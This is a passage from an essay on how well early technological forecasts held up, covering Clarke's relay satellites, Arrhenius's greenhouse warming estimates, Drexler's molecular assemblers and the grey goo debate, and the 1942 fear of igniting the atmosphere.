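Clarke imagined crewed stations with living quarters and laboratories, and a regular rocket service bringing supplies and replacements. Crews were a sensible assumption in 1945, because radio equipment used valves, which burn out, and a large relay station would have needed somebody to change them. He did not foresee the transistor, which is small, durable and uses little power, and which was invented at the end of 1947. For electricity he proposed a steam engine with mirrors to heat the boiler, though he allowed that photoelectric devices might one day convert sunlight directly.

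Telstar, which relayed the first live television across the Atlantic in July 1962, and Syncom 3, the first satellite to stay above one spot, were much smaller than anything he had in mind.

| | Clarke's stations, 1945 | Telstar, 1962 | Syncom 3, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit | 24 hours, above the equator | About 2 hours 40 minutes | 24 hours, above the equator |
| Crew | Yes | None | None |
| Electricity | Solar steam engine | Solar cells | Solar cells |
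| Mass | No limit | 77 kg | About 39 kg |

Telstar's orbit was too low for the service Clarke described. The satellite was within reach of both sides of the Atlantic for only about twenty minutes at a time, and huge aerials had to follow it across the sky. Syncom 2 reached a 24-hour orbit in 1963, but its orbit was tilted, so the satellite drifted north and south each day as seen from the ground. Syncom 3 had no such drift and carried television pictures of the Tokyo Olympics across the Pacific.

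Clarke's worst mistake was to expect atomic rockets within twenty years, with exhaust about a thousand times faster than that of chemical rockets. The prediction appears in an epilogue on atomic power at the end of the printed article. He had sent the paper to the military censor on 7 July 1945 and to the magazine on 13 August, according to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke*, and Hiroshima was bombed between those dates. The United States tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground in the 1960s but never flew one, and their exhaust was only about twice as fast as that of the best chemical engines.

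His factor of a thousand is roughly what follows if all the energy of fission goes into the exhaust, since a million times the energy gives a thousand times the speed. But a reactor has to heat the gas that drives the rocket, and it can't make the gas much hotter than its own materials can stand. Clarke did not mention this problem and apparently did not notice it. He could calculate what he needed in the rest of the article, but here he lacked something he needed, much as Szilard did, because he had no way around the temperature limit.

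### Engineering and money

The chemical rocket had no such gap, because by 1903 physicists knew every physical law it relied on and the fuels existed. Potočnik still could not be sure that people would tolerate long periods of weightlessness, although he thought they probably would and correctly expected that their muscles might waste. Clarke had no direct evidence that radio waves passed between the ground and space, but he could say exactly how to get it, either with a leftover V-2 or by bouncing a signal off the Moon. The US Army detected echoes from the Moon in January 1946, three months after his article appeared.

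A sceptic about spaceflight could not object, as Szilard's critics could, that a necessary element had yet to be found. Once he accepted the rocket equation and the heat released by burning hydrogen, he could only argue that engines and tanks would never be good enough, or that nobody would pay for them. Building rockets in stages greatly weakened the first objection, because a staged rocket could work with fairly ordinary tanks.

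The second objection was the serious one, and the early writers said little about it. Oberth hoped that rockets might become profitable, and Clarke argued that his stations would cost less than the ground networks they replaced. Militaries ended up paying for most of the development, because a rocket that can reach space can also carry a warhead to another country. Germany built the V-2 to bombard cities. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a Soviet long-range missile, and the ones that launched Telstar and Syncom were developed from the American Thor missile.

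Under the heading "The Most Dreadful Weapon", Potočnik described how a giant mirror in orbit could turn concentrated sunlight on an enemy. Nobody has built one, but the kind of rocket he wanted to use to carry parts of his station into orbit became a weapon. The V-2 killed several thousand people within sixteen years of his book.

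## Greenhouse warming inferred from physics before it was observed

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if its air held more carbon dioxide. Szilard, Tsiolkovsky and Clarke were thinking about things that nobody had built, but people were already adding carbon dioxide to the air by burning coal. Nobody could test the effect on the whole planet in a laboratory, and the warming would take decades to stand out from ordinary variation in the weather.

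### The heat balance

In the 1820s the French scientist Joseph Fourier asked why sunlight does not keep heating the Earth until it is as hot as the Sun. According to Global Warming Science's *The History of the Greenhouse Effect*, he answered that the warm ground gives off invisible "dark radiation", now called infrared, which carries the heat away. The temperature settles where the heat going out equals the sunlight coming in. Fourier also thought that air lets sunlight in more easily than it lets infrared out.

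Physicists later found that a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T (degrees Celsius plus 273). The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, so without gases that trap infrared

5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ = 240

T ≈ 255, or −18°C

The real average is about 15°C, 33 degrees warmer. Arrhenius made the same comparison in *Worlds in the Making* (1908) and got 30 degrees.

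In 1856 Eunice Foote, an American amateur scientist, put a glass tube of carbon dioxide in the sun and found that the gas heated up. She suggested that an atmosphere with more of it would have made the Earth warmer. She was right, although her experiment measured heating by sunlight, and the greenhouse effect depends on infrared from the ground. Three years later the Irish physicist John Tyndall measured how well gases absorb infrared. Water vapour was the most important, but carbon dioxide also absorbed it well, despite making up only a few parts in ten thousand of the air. Spencer Weart's history for AIP, *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), says that scientists ignored Foote's note and that Tyndall did not know of it.

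### How Arrhenius calculated the warming

Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. He needed to know how much infrared carbon dioxide and water vapour each absorb in the atmosphere, but he could not afford the apparatus to measure this. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature of the Ground* (1896), he instead used an American astronomer's measurements of heat from the Moon. The Moon's rays cross more air when it is low and more water vapour on damp nights, so he could separate the effects of the two gases by comparing 24 series of measurements. The data were rough. In three places they implied that a gas strengthened the rays passing through it. He called this a physical absurdity and replaced those values with zero.

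He then calculated how much more infrared the air would stop if it held more carbon dioxide, and found the ground temperature that would restore the balance between incoming and outgoing heat. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. So he assumed that relative humidity would stay the same, raised the amount of vapour to match the new temperature, and repeated the calculation until the answer stopped changing. He did this for thirteen bands of latitude, each season and five concentrations of carbon dioxide, which gave him about 250 results.

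Water vapour amplifies warming like a chain reaction with k below 1. If each degree of warming adds enough vapour to cause another half a degree, an initial degree grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 degrees.

Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would raise the average annual temperature by between 4.95°C near the equator and 6.05°C in the far north. He also noticed that each time carbon dioxide is multiplied by the same factor, the temperature rises by about the same number of degrees. He warned that he had extrapolated beyond 1.5 times the carbon dioxide level of his day and that the larger figures were probably too high. By 1908 he had lowered his estimate for a doubling to 4°C.

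### A distant and welcome change

In his 1896 paper, Arrhenius did not say outright that burning coal would warm the Earth, but he quoted an estimate by his colleague Arvid Högbom that the world burned 500 million tons of coal a year, enough to increase the carbon dioxide in the air by about a thousandth. At that rate, a doubling would take a thousand years if all the added gas stayed in the air, and Högbom thought the oceans would absorb five-sixths of it. Arrhenius expected a doubling to take perhaps three thousand years, according to AIP. Coal burning then grew quickly, and NASA Earth Observatory reports that by 1904 he expected a noticeable change in the air within a few centuries.

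Arrhenius looked forward to the warming. In his 1908 book, quoted in the history of science magazine Distillations, he promised "more equable and better climates", especially in the colder parts of the Earth, and larger harvests. The German chemist Walther Nernst even imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to speed up the warming.

### Ångström's tube

In 1900 another Swedish scientist, Knut Ångström, published an experiment that seemed to refute this. His assistant, Herr Koch, shone infrared through a 30-centimetre tube of carbon dioxide, then cut the pressure by a third. The amount getting through rose by no more than 0.4%. Ångström concluded that the absorption was "saturated", meaning that carbon dioxide already absorbed nearly all the infrared it could, so adding more would make almost no difference.

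The objection convinced nearly everyone, because it set a direct measurement against a long calculation from patchy data. Instruments of the time also showed water vapour's absorption completely overlapping that of carbon dioxide, which seemed to strengthen the objection. In 1901 the Monthly Weather Review used Ångström's result to warn geologists against Arrhenius's theory. Arrhenius replied that the upper air was what mattered and that it was very dry, but hardly anyone noticed. Most scientists also believed that nature kept itself in balance, and the oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air. As late as 1951 a standard American handbook of meteorology said that scientists had abandoned the theory because water vapour already absorbed the radiation.

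Koch's measurement was slightly wrong. The true change was about 1%, but Ångström would probably have dismissed that too. Ångström's more serious mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single layer.

*A Saturated Gassy Argument* (Weart and Pierrehumbert, 2007) explains that each layer of air absorbs infrared from below and sends some of it up and some down. The heat escapes to space from a height where the air above is too thin to stop it. Adding carbon dioxide raises that height. Higher air is colder and radiates less, so the Earth takes in more heat than it loses. Every layer down to the ground then warms until the balance returns.

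On average the heat escapes from about 5 km up, where the temperature is about −18°C. Air cools by about 6.5°C for each kilometre of height. If doubled carbon dioxide raises the escape level by 150 metres, the heat leaves from air that is colder by

0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1°C

and the layers below must warm by about the same amount to make up for it. This works even if the air near the ground is completely opaque.

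The absorption is not saturated at every wavelength anyway. Pierrehumbert (writing as raypierre, 2007) uses modern measurements in *Part II* of the same article to show that, before industry began adding more, carbon dioxide blocked nearly all infrared only between about 13.5 and 17 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Where the gas lets through 0.7% of the infrared, doubling it has almost no effect, but where it lets through 90%, doubling it reduces that to 81%. The blocked range therefore widens as the concentration rises.

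Scientists learned these details through research that the American military paid for in the 1940s. The research covered the high, thin air where bombers flew, partly because the military hoped to detect enemy aircraft by their infrared radiation. The researchers found that at low pressure the absorption of each gas breaks up into narrow lines with gaps between them, so carbon dioxide can block rays that water vapour lets through. Air at those heights also contains very little water vapour.

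Weart and Pierrehumbert think physicists could have settled the main point in the 1920s if anyone had cared enough. That seems right, since Arrhenius had included a version of it in his 1896 paper. He placed the layer that radiates to space about 15 km up and estimated that it was 42°C colder than the layer absorbing heat near the ground. But corrections for clouds and oceans nearly cancelled this one, so he left it out of his main calculation.

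### From Callendar to Manabe and Wetherald

In 1938 Guy Callendar, an English expert on steam, revived the theory in his spare time. He collected old measurements and concluded that carbon dioxide had risen by about 10% in a century and that the Earth had warmed. He understood that more of the gas raises the height from which heat escapes to space. He estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 2°C, in some distant future, and he did not mind the prospect either.

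Callendar's critics were mostly wrong about the future, but they had good reasons to doubt his evidence. The old measurements of carbon dioxide were unreliable, and his calculation ignored the heat that rising air carries. He had the right mechanism, but he offered the warming before 1940 as proof of it, and AIP notes that later research attributed that warming mainly to natural causes.

In the 1950s Gilbert Plass, a Canadian-born physicist, used new infrared data and a digital computer to calculate how radiation passes through each layer of the atmosphere. In 1956 he published an estimate of 3.6°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists still didn't know whether the gas was building up in the atmosphere. Charles Keeling began measuring it precisely in 1958 and soon showed that it was, which meant the oceans were not absorbing all the emissions.

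In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, working for the US government, published the first calculation that dealt properly with rising air as well as radiation. Their model was a single column of air and, like Arrhenius, they assumed that relative humidity stayed fixed. Doubling carbon dioxide warmed the ground by about 2.4°C, but by only about 1.3°C when they fixed the amount of water vapour instead. They also found that the stratosphere, the layer above about 12 km, would cool. A brighter Sun would have warmed it, so later scientists could use its temperature to tell the two causes apart. Satellites and balloons have since recorded the cooling.

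| Estimate | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 5 to 6°C |
| Arrhenius, 1908 | 4°C |
| Callendar, 1938 | 2°C |
| Plass, 1956 | 3.6°C |
| Manabe and Wetherald, 1967 | 2.4°C |
| Current estimates | Mostly 2.5 to 4°C |

The early figures are all within a factor of about two of the modern central estimate of 3°C. Some of this agreement was luck, because Arrhenius and Callendar both left out processes that mattered and their errors partly cancelled.

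### The modern formula

Scientists now summarise the direct effect of carbon dioxide in one line:

extra heating = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

C₀ is the old concentration, C is the new one, and the result is in watts per square metre. The formula is a modern form of Arrhenius's rule, because the logarithm grows by the same amount each time the concentration doubles. The usual explanation is that carbon dioxide's absorption weakens by roughly the same factor with each step away from the centre of its band, so each doubling widens the range of wavelengths the gas blocks by about the same amount.

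Before industry the air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide. It now holds about 425. The formula gives

doubling: 5.35 × ln(560/280) ≈ 3.7 W/m²

rise so far: 5.35 × ln(425/280) ≈ 2.2 W/m²

The rise so far therefore has about 60% of the heating effect of a full doubling. If a doubling eventually brings 3°C of warming, 425 parts per million will eventually bring about 1.8°C. The Earth was about 1.5°C warmer in 2024 than in the late nineteenth century, and the long-term trend is a little below that. The two figures should not match exactly, because the oceans warm slowly, methane and other gases add heat, and pollution particles reflect some sunlight.

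### A test of 17 projections

A good fit to past temperatures proves little if the modeller already knew them. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared each projection only with temperatures recorded after it was published, up to 2017 at the latest. They searched the literature for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide, and added the main projections of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. This gave them 17 projections for the main analysis, published between 1970 and 2001.

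They first checked whether each projection had the right rate of warming, counting it as consistent if the gap between projected and observed warming was within the margin of error. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four had too much warming, and three had too little.

This first test is partly a test of guesses about human behaviour, since a model can have perfect physics and still fail because people burned less coal than the modeller assumed. So the researchers also compared the amount of warming per unit of extra heating:

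warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in heating)

By this measure 14 of the 17 were consistent.

The best-known projection in the set is the middle scenario that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988, the year he testified to Congress. It overestimated the warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that heating would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because of methane and the industrial gases called halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the physics accounts for an error of only about a fifth.

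The hit rate is impressive, but the 17 projections amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, because five come from two of Hansen's papers. One of the researchers, Gavin Schmidt, also works at Hansen's old institute, though the team published its data and code, according to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists. A projection with a wide margin of error is more likely to count as a hit. Several of the 1970s models got the temperature right because two mistakes cancelled out: they ignored the time the oceans take to warm, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

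Still, the researchers chose projections by a published rule, not by whether they had come true, so their results are much better evidence than a list of famous successes. The early projections were also bold, because the world then seemed to have been cooling for decades.

### The claims that held and the ones that failed

Arrhenius's predictions from the greenhouse mechanism have broadly come true. He expected more warming on land than at sea, in winter than in summer, and by night than by day. He also thought that melting snow would move the greatest warming towards the poles. His estimate of the amount of warming was too high, but close enough to show that the effect would matter.

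Arrhenius's date was wrong mainly because he assumed that people would keep burning coal at the 1890s rate. At that rate, it would take a thousand years to release as much carbon dioxide as the air already held. Emissions have since grown by about 2.5% a year on average, which shortens that to about 132 years. He could not have predicted this growth from the physics of infrared. About half of the gas has also stayed in the air, instead of the sixth that Högbom expected, because the deep ocean absorbs it too slowly. A doubling could come late this century.

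He was most wrong about the harm warming could do. He had some grounds for optimism, since extra carbon dioxide does help many plants grow, and fossils showed that forests had once flourished in the Arctic. But that warmer world had no coastal cities, or farmers who depended on its rainfall. His own paper also contained a reason to worry, because it estimated that the last ice age, which buried Sweden under ice, was only 4 or 5 degrees colder than his own time.

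## Molecular nanotechnology and the "grey goo" forecast

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler argued that engineers would one day build machines smaller than a living cell that could assemble almost anything, molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He also warned that such machines might get loose and consume the living world, a danger that became known as "grey goo". Nobody has built such a machine, so scientists have not been able to check Drexler's forecast the way they could eventually check Arrhenius's against thermometer readings.

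### From Feynman's lecture to the assembler

The idea goes back to a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at Caltech on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) saw nothing in the laws of physics to stop people arranging atoms one at a time. He imagined factories building smaller factories.

Drexler proposed starting from biology. Proteins are chains that fold into definite shapes, and cells use them as machine parts. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that chemists who learned to design new proteins could build molecular machinery that holds reactive molecules in place with atomic precision, and then use it to make other materials. Chemists have since made good progress on the first step, protein design. In 2024 David Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer.

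This path ends in the molecular assembler, a device that controls chemical reactions by bringing reactive molecules together in precise positions. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's 1986 description, in which a box supports a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm, directed by a coded tape, adds them to an unfinished structure, where they bond on contact. To copy itself, the assembler also needs energy, raw materials, a tape reader and probably a small computer.

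Drexler's best argument was that living cells already contain molecular machines. The ribosome reads a coded strand and joins amino acids into a protein in the order it specifies, and whole cells copy themselves. So neither quantum effects nor the constant jostling of molecules can rule out molecular machines in general. But ribosomes make soft chains that fold up in water, while Drexler wanted machines that could build stiff solids such as diamond.

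In *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, he calculated whether heat would shake such machines too much for them to work. The basic calculation is short. Heat makes a springy arm wobble by a typical distance of

√(thermal energy / stiffness)

At room temperature the thermal energy is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the wobble is

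√(4.1 × 10⁻²¹ / 10) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ m, or 0.02 nanometres

Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. The chance that the tip is 0.1 nanometres or more out of place in a given direction is about one in a million. If the arm is twice as stiff, the chance falls below one in a hundred billion. A machine that has to place a billion atoms to copy itself would make about a thousand mistakes per copy with the first arm and usually none with the second.

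The calculation shows that a stiff enough arm can reach the right place, but not that the molecules will react in the right way once there. That second question became central to the argument over assemblers.

### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler estimated that the parts of a replicator would come to less than 150 million atoms, and he allowed a billion to be safe. He assumed that its arm could place a million atoms a second. Some fast enzymes process molecules at nearly that rate, and a very short arm can move very quickly. The machine would therefore copy itself in

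1,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which is enough time for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

Each machine becomes two, so in the terms used for chain reactions, k is 2. A billion atoms, mostly carbon, weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so after ten hours the 69 billion machines together weigh about 1.4 milligrams. After 66 doublings, or about 18 hours, they weigh more than a ton. After 138 doublings, a little over 38 hours, they would outweigh the Earth.

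Drexler did not expect that to happen, because he imagined the first replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals that would run out long before. The grey goo warning depends on the further assumption that a replicator could live on whatever it found outdoors. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a laboratory accident could start this if nobody had prepared.

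The arithmetic of doubling can't support that assumption. Real bacteria also double in fifteen or twenty minutes, but they have not consumed the planet, because they run out of food, get too hot or dry, or get eaten.

### Food, travel and heat

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out what would limit the machines in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He began with a smaller machine than Drexler's, made of 70 million atoms and able to copy itself in 100 seconds. He first assumed unlimited food and energy and no distance to cover, in which case its descendants could use up all the carbon in living things in a little over two hours.

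The machines would have to consume living things, because ordinary rock contains too little carbon and hardly any usable energy. Designs like Drexler's also need elements that are scarce in living matter. Up to 8% of such a machine is sulphur, compared with about 0.2% of a human body, so collecting enough sulphur might make a machine take 41 times as long to copy itself. Machines drifting on the wind would also need about a month to spread from one place to the whole world.

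Freitas considered waste heat a tighter limit. He used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machinery with foreseeable methods would release about 100 million joules. All the living matter on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so if the machines convert half of it in their final doubling, they release

2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 100,000,000 = 2.5 × 10²³ joules

If the Earth warms by 4°C, it radiates roughly an extra 10¹⁶ watts into space. At that rate, getting rid of the heat from the last doubling takes

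2.5 × 10²³ / 10¹⁶ = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 9½ months

The doubling before it involves half as much material and takes half as long, and so on back, so the whole process takes twice as long as the last doubling. That is about 19 months, close to the 20 months that Freitas gives. (If the machines were nearly pure carbon, there would be enough carbon for only about a quarter of this mass, and the time would shrink to between four and five months.)

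| Limit | Effect in Freitas's analysis | How replicators might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel on the wind from one site | About a month to cover the Earth | Someone releases them at 10,000 sites, which cuts it to six hours |
| Scarce elements, above all sulphur | Copying takes up to 41 times as long | A design that needs less of them |
| Waste heat, with warming held to 4°C | About 20 months | Run hotter and finish in weeks, or waste less energy |

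None of these limits makes grey goo impossible. Freitas's main conclusion was that people could detect it in time, because machines that worked fast would produce detectable heat. He also thought that omnivorous replicators were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be very hard to design. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on free-foraging artificial replicators, and satellites to watch the Earth's surface for hot spots.

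He seems too optimistic about detection. In one of his own scenarios, airborne machines live on carbon dioxide and sunlight, and they multiply from 1% of the number needed to block out the Sun to the full number in about three and a half hours. He estimated that instruments of the time could first detect them at the 1% level, though he thought better dust monitors might detect them much earlier.

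Freitas's defences also assume a very advanced technology. He proposed about 10²¹ machines to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed with another reader, Hal Finney, that the analysis pits extremely sophisticated defenders against attackers less efficient than green plants. Finney wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone could build the defences. McCluskey (2000), in a mailing-list reply, disputed the assumption that all the waste heat would slow the spread.

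These objections are good, but they concern what would happen after somebody had built a replicator that could consume anything, and nobody in the exchange had shown how to build one.

### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, wrote in Scientific American in September 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". Finney (2001) reproduces the article's main passages in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*.

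Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so a machine that adds one atom has to control the neighbouring atoms too. It would need a separate arm for each atom, and so many arms would not fit in a space a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would often stick to the arm that carried it.

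Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and three more in Chemical & Engineering News. Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them. They would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and each molecule's atoms would stay together because they were already bonded. He compared his studies to calculations about chain reactions made before the Manhattan Project.

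Smalley had criticized a proposal that Drexler was not making, although Drexler had given him some excuse. The 1986 book describes the arm as building "atom by atom (or group by group)", and a reader could easily remember only the first half. The fingers argument also fails as a general principle. Ribosomes release what they make, and Freitas and Merkle point out that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings up the other. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose sharp tip can move single atoms and molecules.

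In his first letter, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works only in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler had a way to do such delicate chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, it belonged to a field "that has eluded us for centuries".

Smalley's argument that controlled synthesis needs water came closer to addressing Drexler's claim, but it was overstated. Chemists carry out precise reactions in other liquids every day, and chip makers grow very pure crystals from gases. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but that none had been willing to endorse this argument.

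Drexler responded in the exchange by describing a factory with conveyors, computers and positioning devices, but no enzymes and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Holding the reactants in position would prevent most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules would never meet. He said the supporting analysis in *Nanosystems* had withstood ten years of scrutiny.

Smalley's best point, made in his last letter, was that two molecules pushed together by a robot arm will react, but usually not in the way the builder wants. Every atom near the new bond has to move in the right way, and an arm controls only a few of those movements. Drexler had said that when a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing argument that the list of workable reactions was anything but "a very, very short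 list".

That directly challenged Drexler's actual claim, and the exchange ended there. Drexler had not shown, at least in these letters, that the list was long. He had appealed to general theory and to his book, and the article illustrated only one step, in which a tool adds carbon to a molecule. Smalley gave a plausible reason to expect trouble but did not show that the list was short, and he treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him.

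The two men also disagreed about the danger. Smalley closed by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children" with self-replicating nanobots. Drexler thought that falsely telling the public such things were impossible would lead to a backlash. In his final letter, Smalley was still attacking free-roaming nanobots, although Drexler had just said that his factories would contain none.

### The official reviews, and a change of emphasis

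In 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the British government and found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. This claim is much weaker than Smalley's "not possible" and much easier to defend.

In 2006 the US National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size*, a review that Congress had requested. The council accepted that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but said nobody could yet reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments. That verdict seems right for *Nanosystems*, because its calculations mostly concern parts that nobody knew how to make.

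By then Drexler had moved away from grey goo. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could build another factory, but only from chemicals and instructions that someone supplied, so it could not keep copying itself unaided. Building a replicator that could survive outdoors would be difficult and would have to be done deliberately, and there was little commercial reason to do it. They worried more about new weapons and an arms race.

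The change considerably narrowed the claimed danger. The 1986 claim was that a careless laboratory might release grey goo, but by 2004 the claim was only that a skilled and malicious group might conceivably build it, using technology that did not exist. Public discussion has mostly kept to the 1986 version.

### Placing atoms in 2025

People can now put single atoms where they want them, within narrow limits. *An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon*, published in 2025 by Edlbauer and colleagues in Sydney, describes a small quantum computer built around phosphorus atoms. To make this kind of device, researchers start with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen. They use the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to remove hydrogen atoms at chosen spots, where a gas containing phosphorus then reacts with the silicon through ordinary chemistry. Finally, they cover the whole surface with more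 silicon.

This is atomic precision, but it is far from an assembler. The method places one element in one material, and the microscope is enormously larger than anything it makes. Speed is also a problem. An instrument placing one atom a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years to place the billion atoms in Drexler's replicator, which was supposed to place them in 17 minutes.

Chemists have also built molecules that work a little like ribosomes. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring that travels along a molecular thread, picks up amino acids in order and joins them into a short chain. Each bond takes hours to form, and the order of the amino acids on the thread fixes the product in advance. No published device uses positional control to build a working copy of its own mechanism, or even a large part of one.

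### Testing the claim

A working assembler would confirm Drexler's claim that assemblers are possible, but researchers could learn a great deal before building one. They could test whether a tool can add carbon to a growing piece of diamond, pick up more carbon and repeat this thousands of times with a known error rate. Success would refute Smalley's short list, at least for diamond. If many well-equipped groups tried a wide range of tools, and the carbon kept sticking to the tip or landing in the wrong place, Smalley would probably be right about diamond. Other materials would remain untested. Freitas and Merkle are right that proving every possible design impossible is a daunting task, but the lack of such a proof does not show that an assembler is feasible.

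Grey goo would need a separate demonstration. A later replicator design by Drexler, described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, sits in a special chemical bath that supplies whatever it needs. Even if somebody built that machine, it would not show that a machine could live on leaves and soil. (Recent warnings about mirror bacteria, living cells built from mirror-image molecules, do not depend on assemblers.)

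Forty years without an assembler tell us surprisingly little about whether one is possible, because no government has run a large programme to build one. Suppose someone in 1986 gave assemblers a 50% chance of being possible, and thought that if they were, small scattered projects had a 5% chance of building one by now. After forty years without a device, the chance that they are possible should fall only to

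(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

If a huge programme with an 80% chance of success had instead been tried and failed, the figure would have fallen to about 17%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the amount of effort matters more than the number of years. Smalley's supporters could fairly add that governments did not fund such a programme partly because most chemists who looked at the idea were unconvinced.

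The lack of an assembler does count against people who predicted when one would be built. Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019. They noted that 45 years passed between the first hand-operated self-copying machine, made of blocks in 1957, and the first automatic one, made of Lego in 2002. They then added 45 years to the early 1970s, when biologists had assembled a living amoeba from the parts of others. There was no reason to expect the two intervals to match. Freitas and Merkle also wrote that the schedule depended far more on budgets than on technical difficulty, which lets a believer blame any delay on a lack of money. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s, which has not happened.

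## Foreseen dangers that did not arrive and planned technologies that were dropped

Grey goo is still an open question because nobody has built a replicator that could consume the living world. Scientists have learned much more about three other warnings. In 1942 physicists worried that an atomic bomb would set the air on fire. In 1974 biologists worried that bacteria carrying spliced genes would spread disease. Later, critics of particle colliders worried that a collider would destroy the Earth. None of these disasters happened, but the reasons differ, and one part of the biologists' warning may have been right.

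### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer, Teller, Bethe and other physicists met in Berkeley to discuss bomb design. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make deuterium (heavy hydrogen) fuse. He asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, and that energy might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too. If this continued, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

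Oppenheimer took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Bethe thought the trip unnecessary. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus. He did a quick calculation, found the reaction extremely unlikely, and soon convinced Teller.

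Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in LA-602, a secret report of 1946. Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse. It loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape through the transparent air. For each temperature, the three physicists calculated

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

While this is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

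Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists made pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and that every fusion would release 17.7 MeV, the most that any likely outcome could supply. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The historian Wellerstein, in a comment reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), says that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, which the physicists found a bit uncomfortable.

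That lowest point came at a temperature of about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, while a real fireball heats the air to a few million. A bomb would also have to heat a great deal of air. The fast particles from each fusion travel about 57 metres before they stop, so they would escape from a smaller ball of hot air and take their energy with them. A ball with that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, each of which would need about 15 MeV:

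energy needed: 4 × 10³¹ × 15 = 6 × 10³² MeV

energy from fissioning 1 kg: 5 × 10²⁶ MeV

uranium needed: 6 × 10³² / 5 × 10²⁶ = 1,200,000 kg

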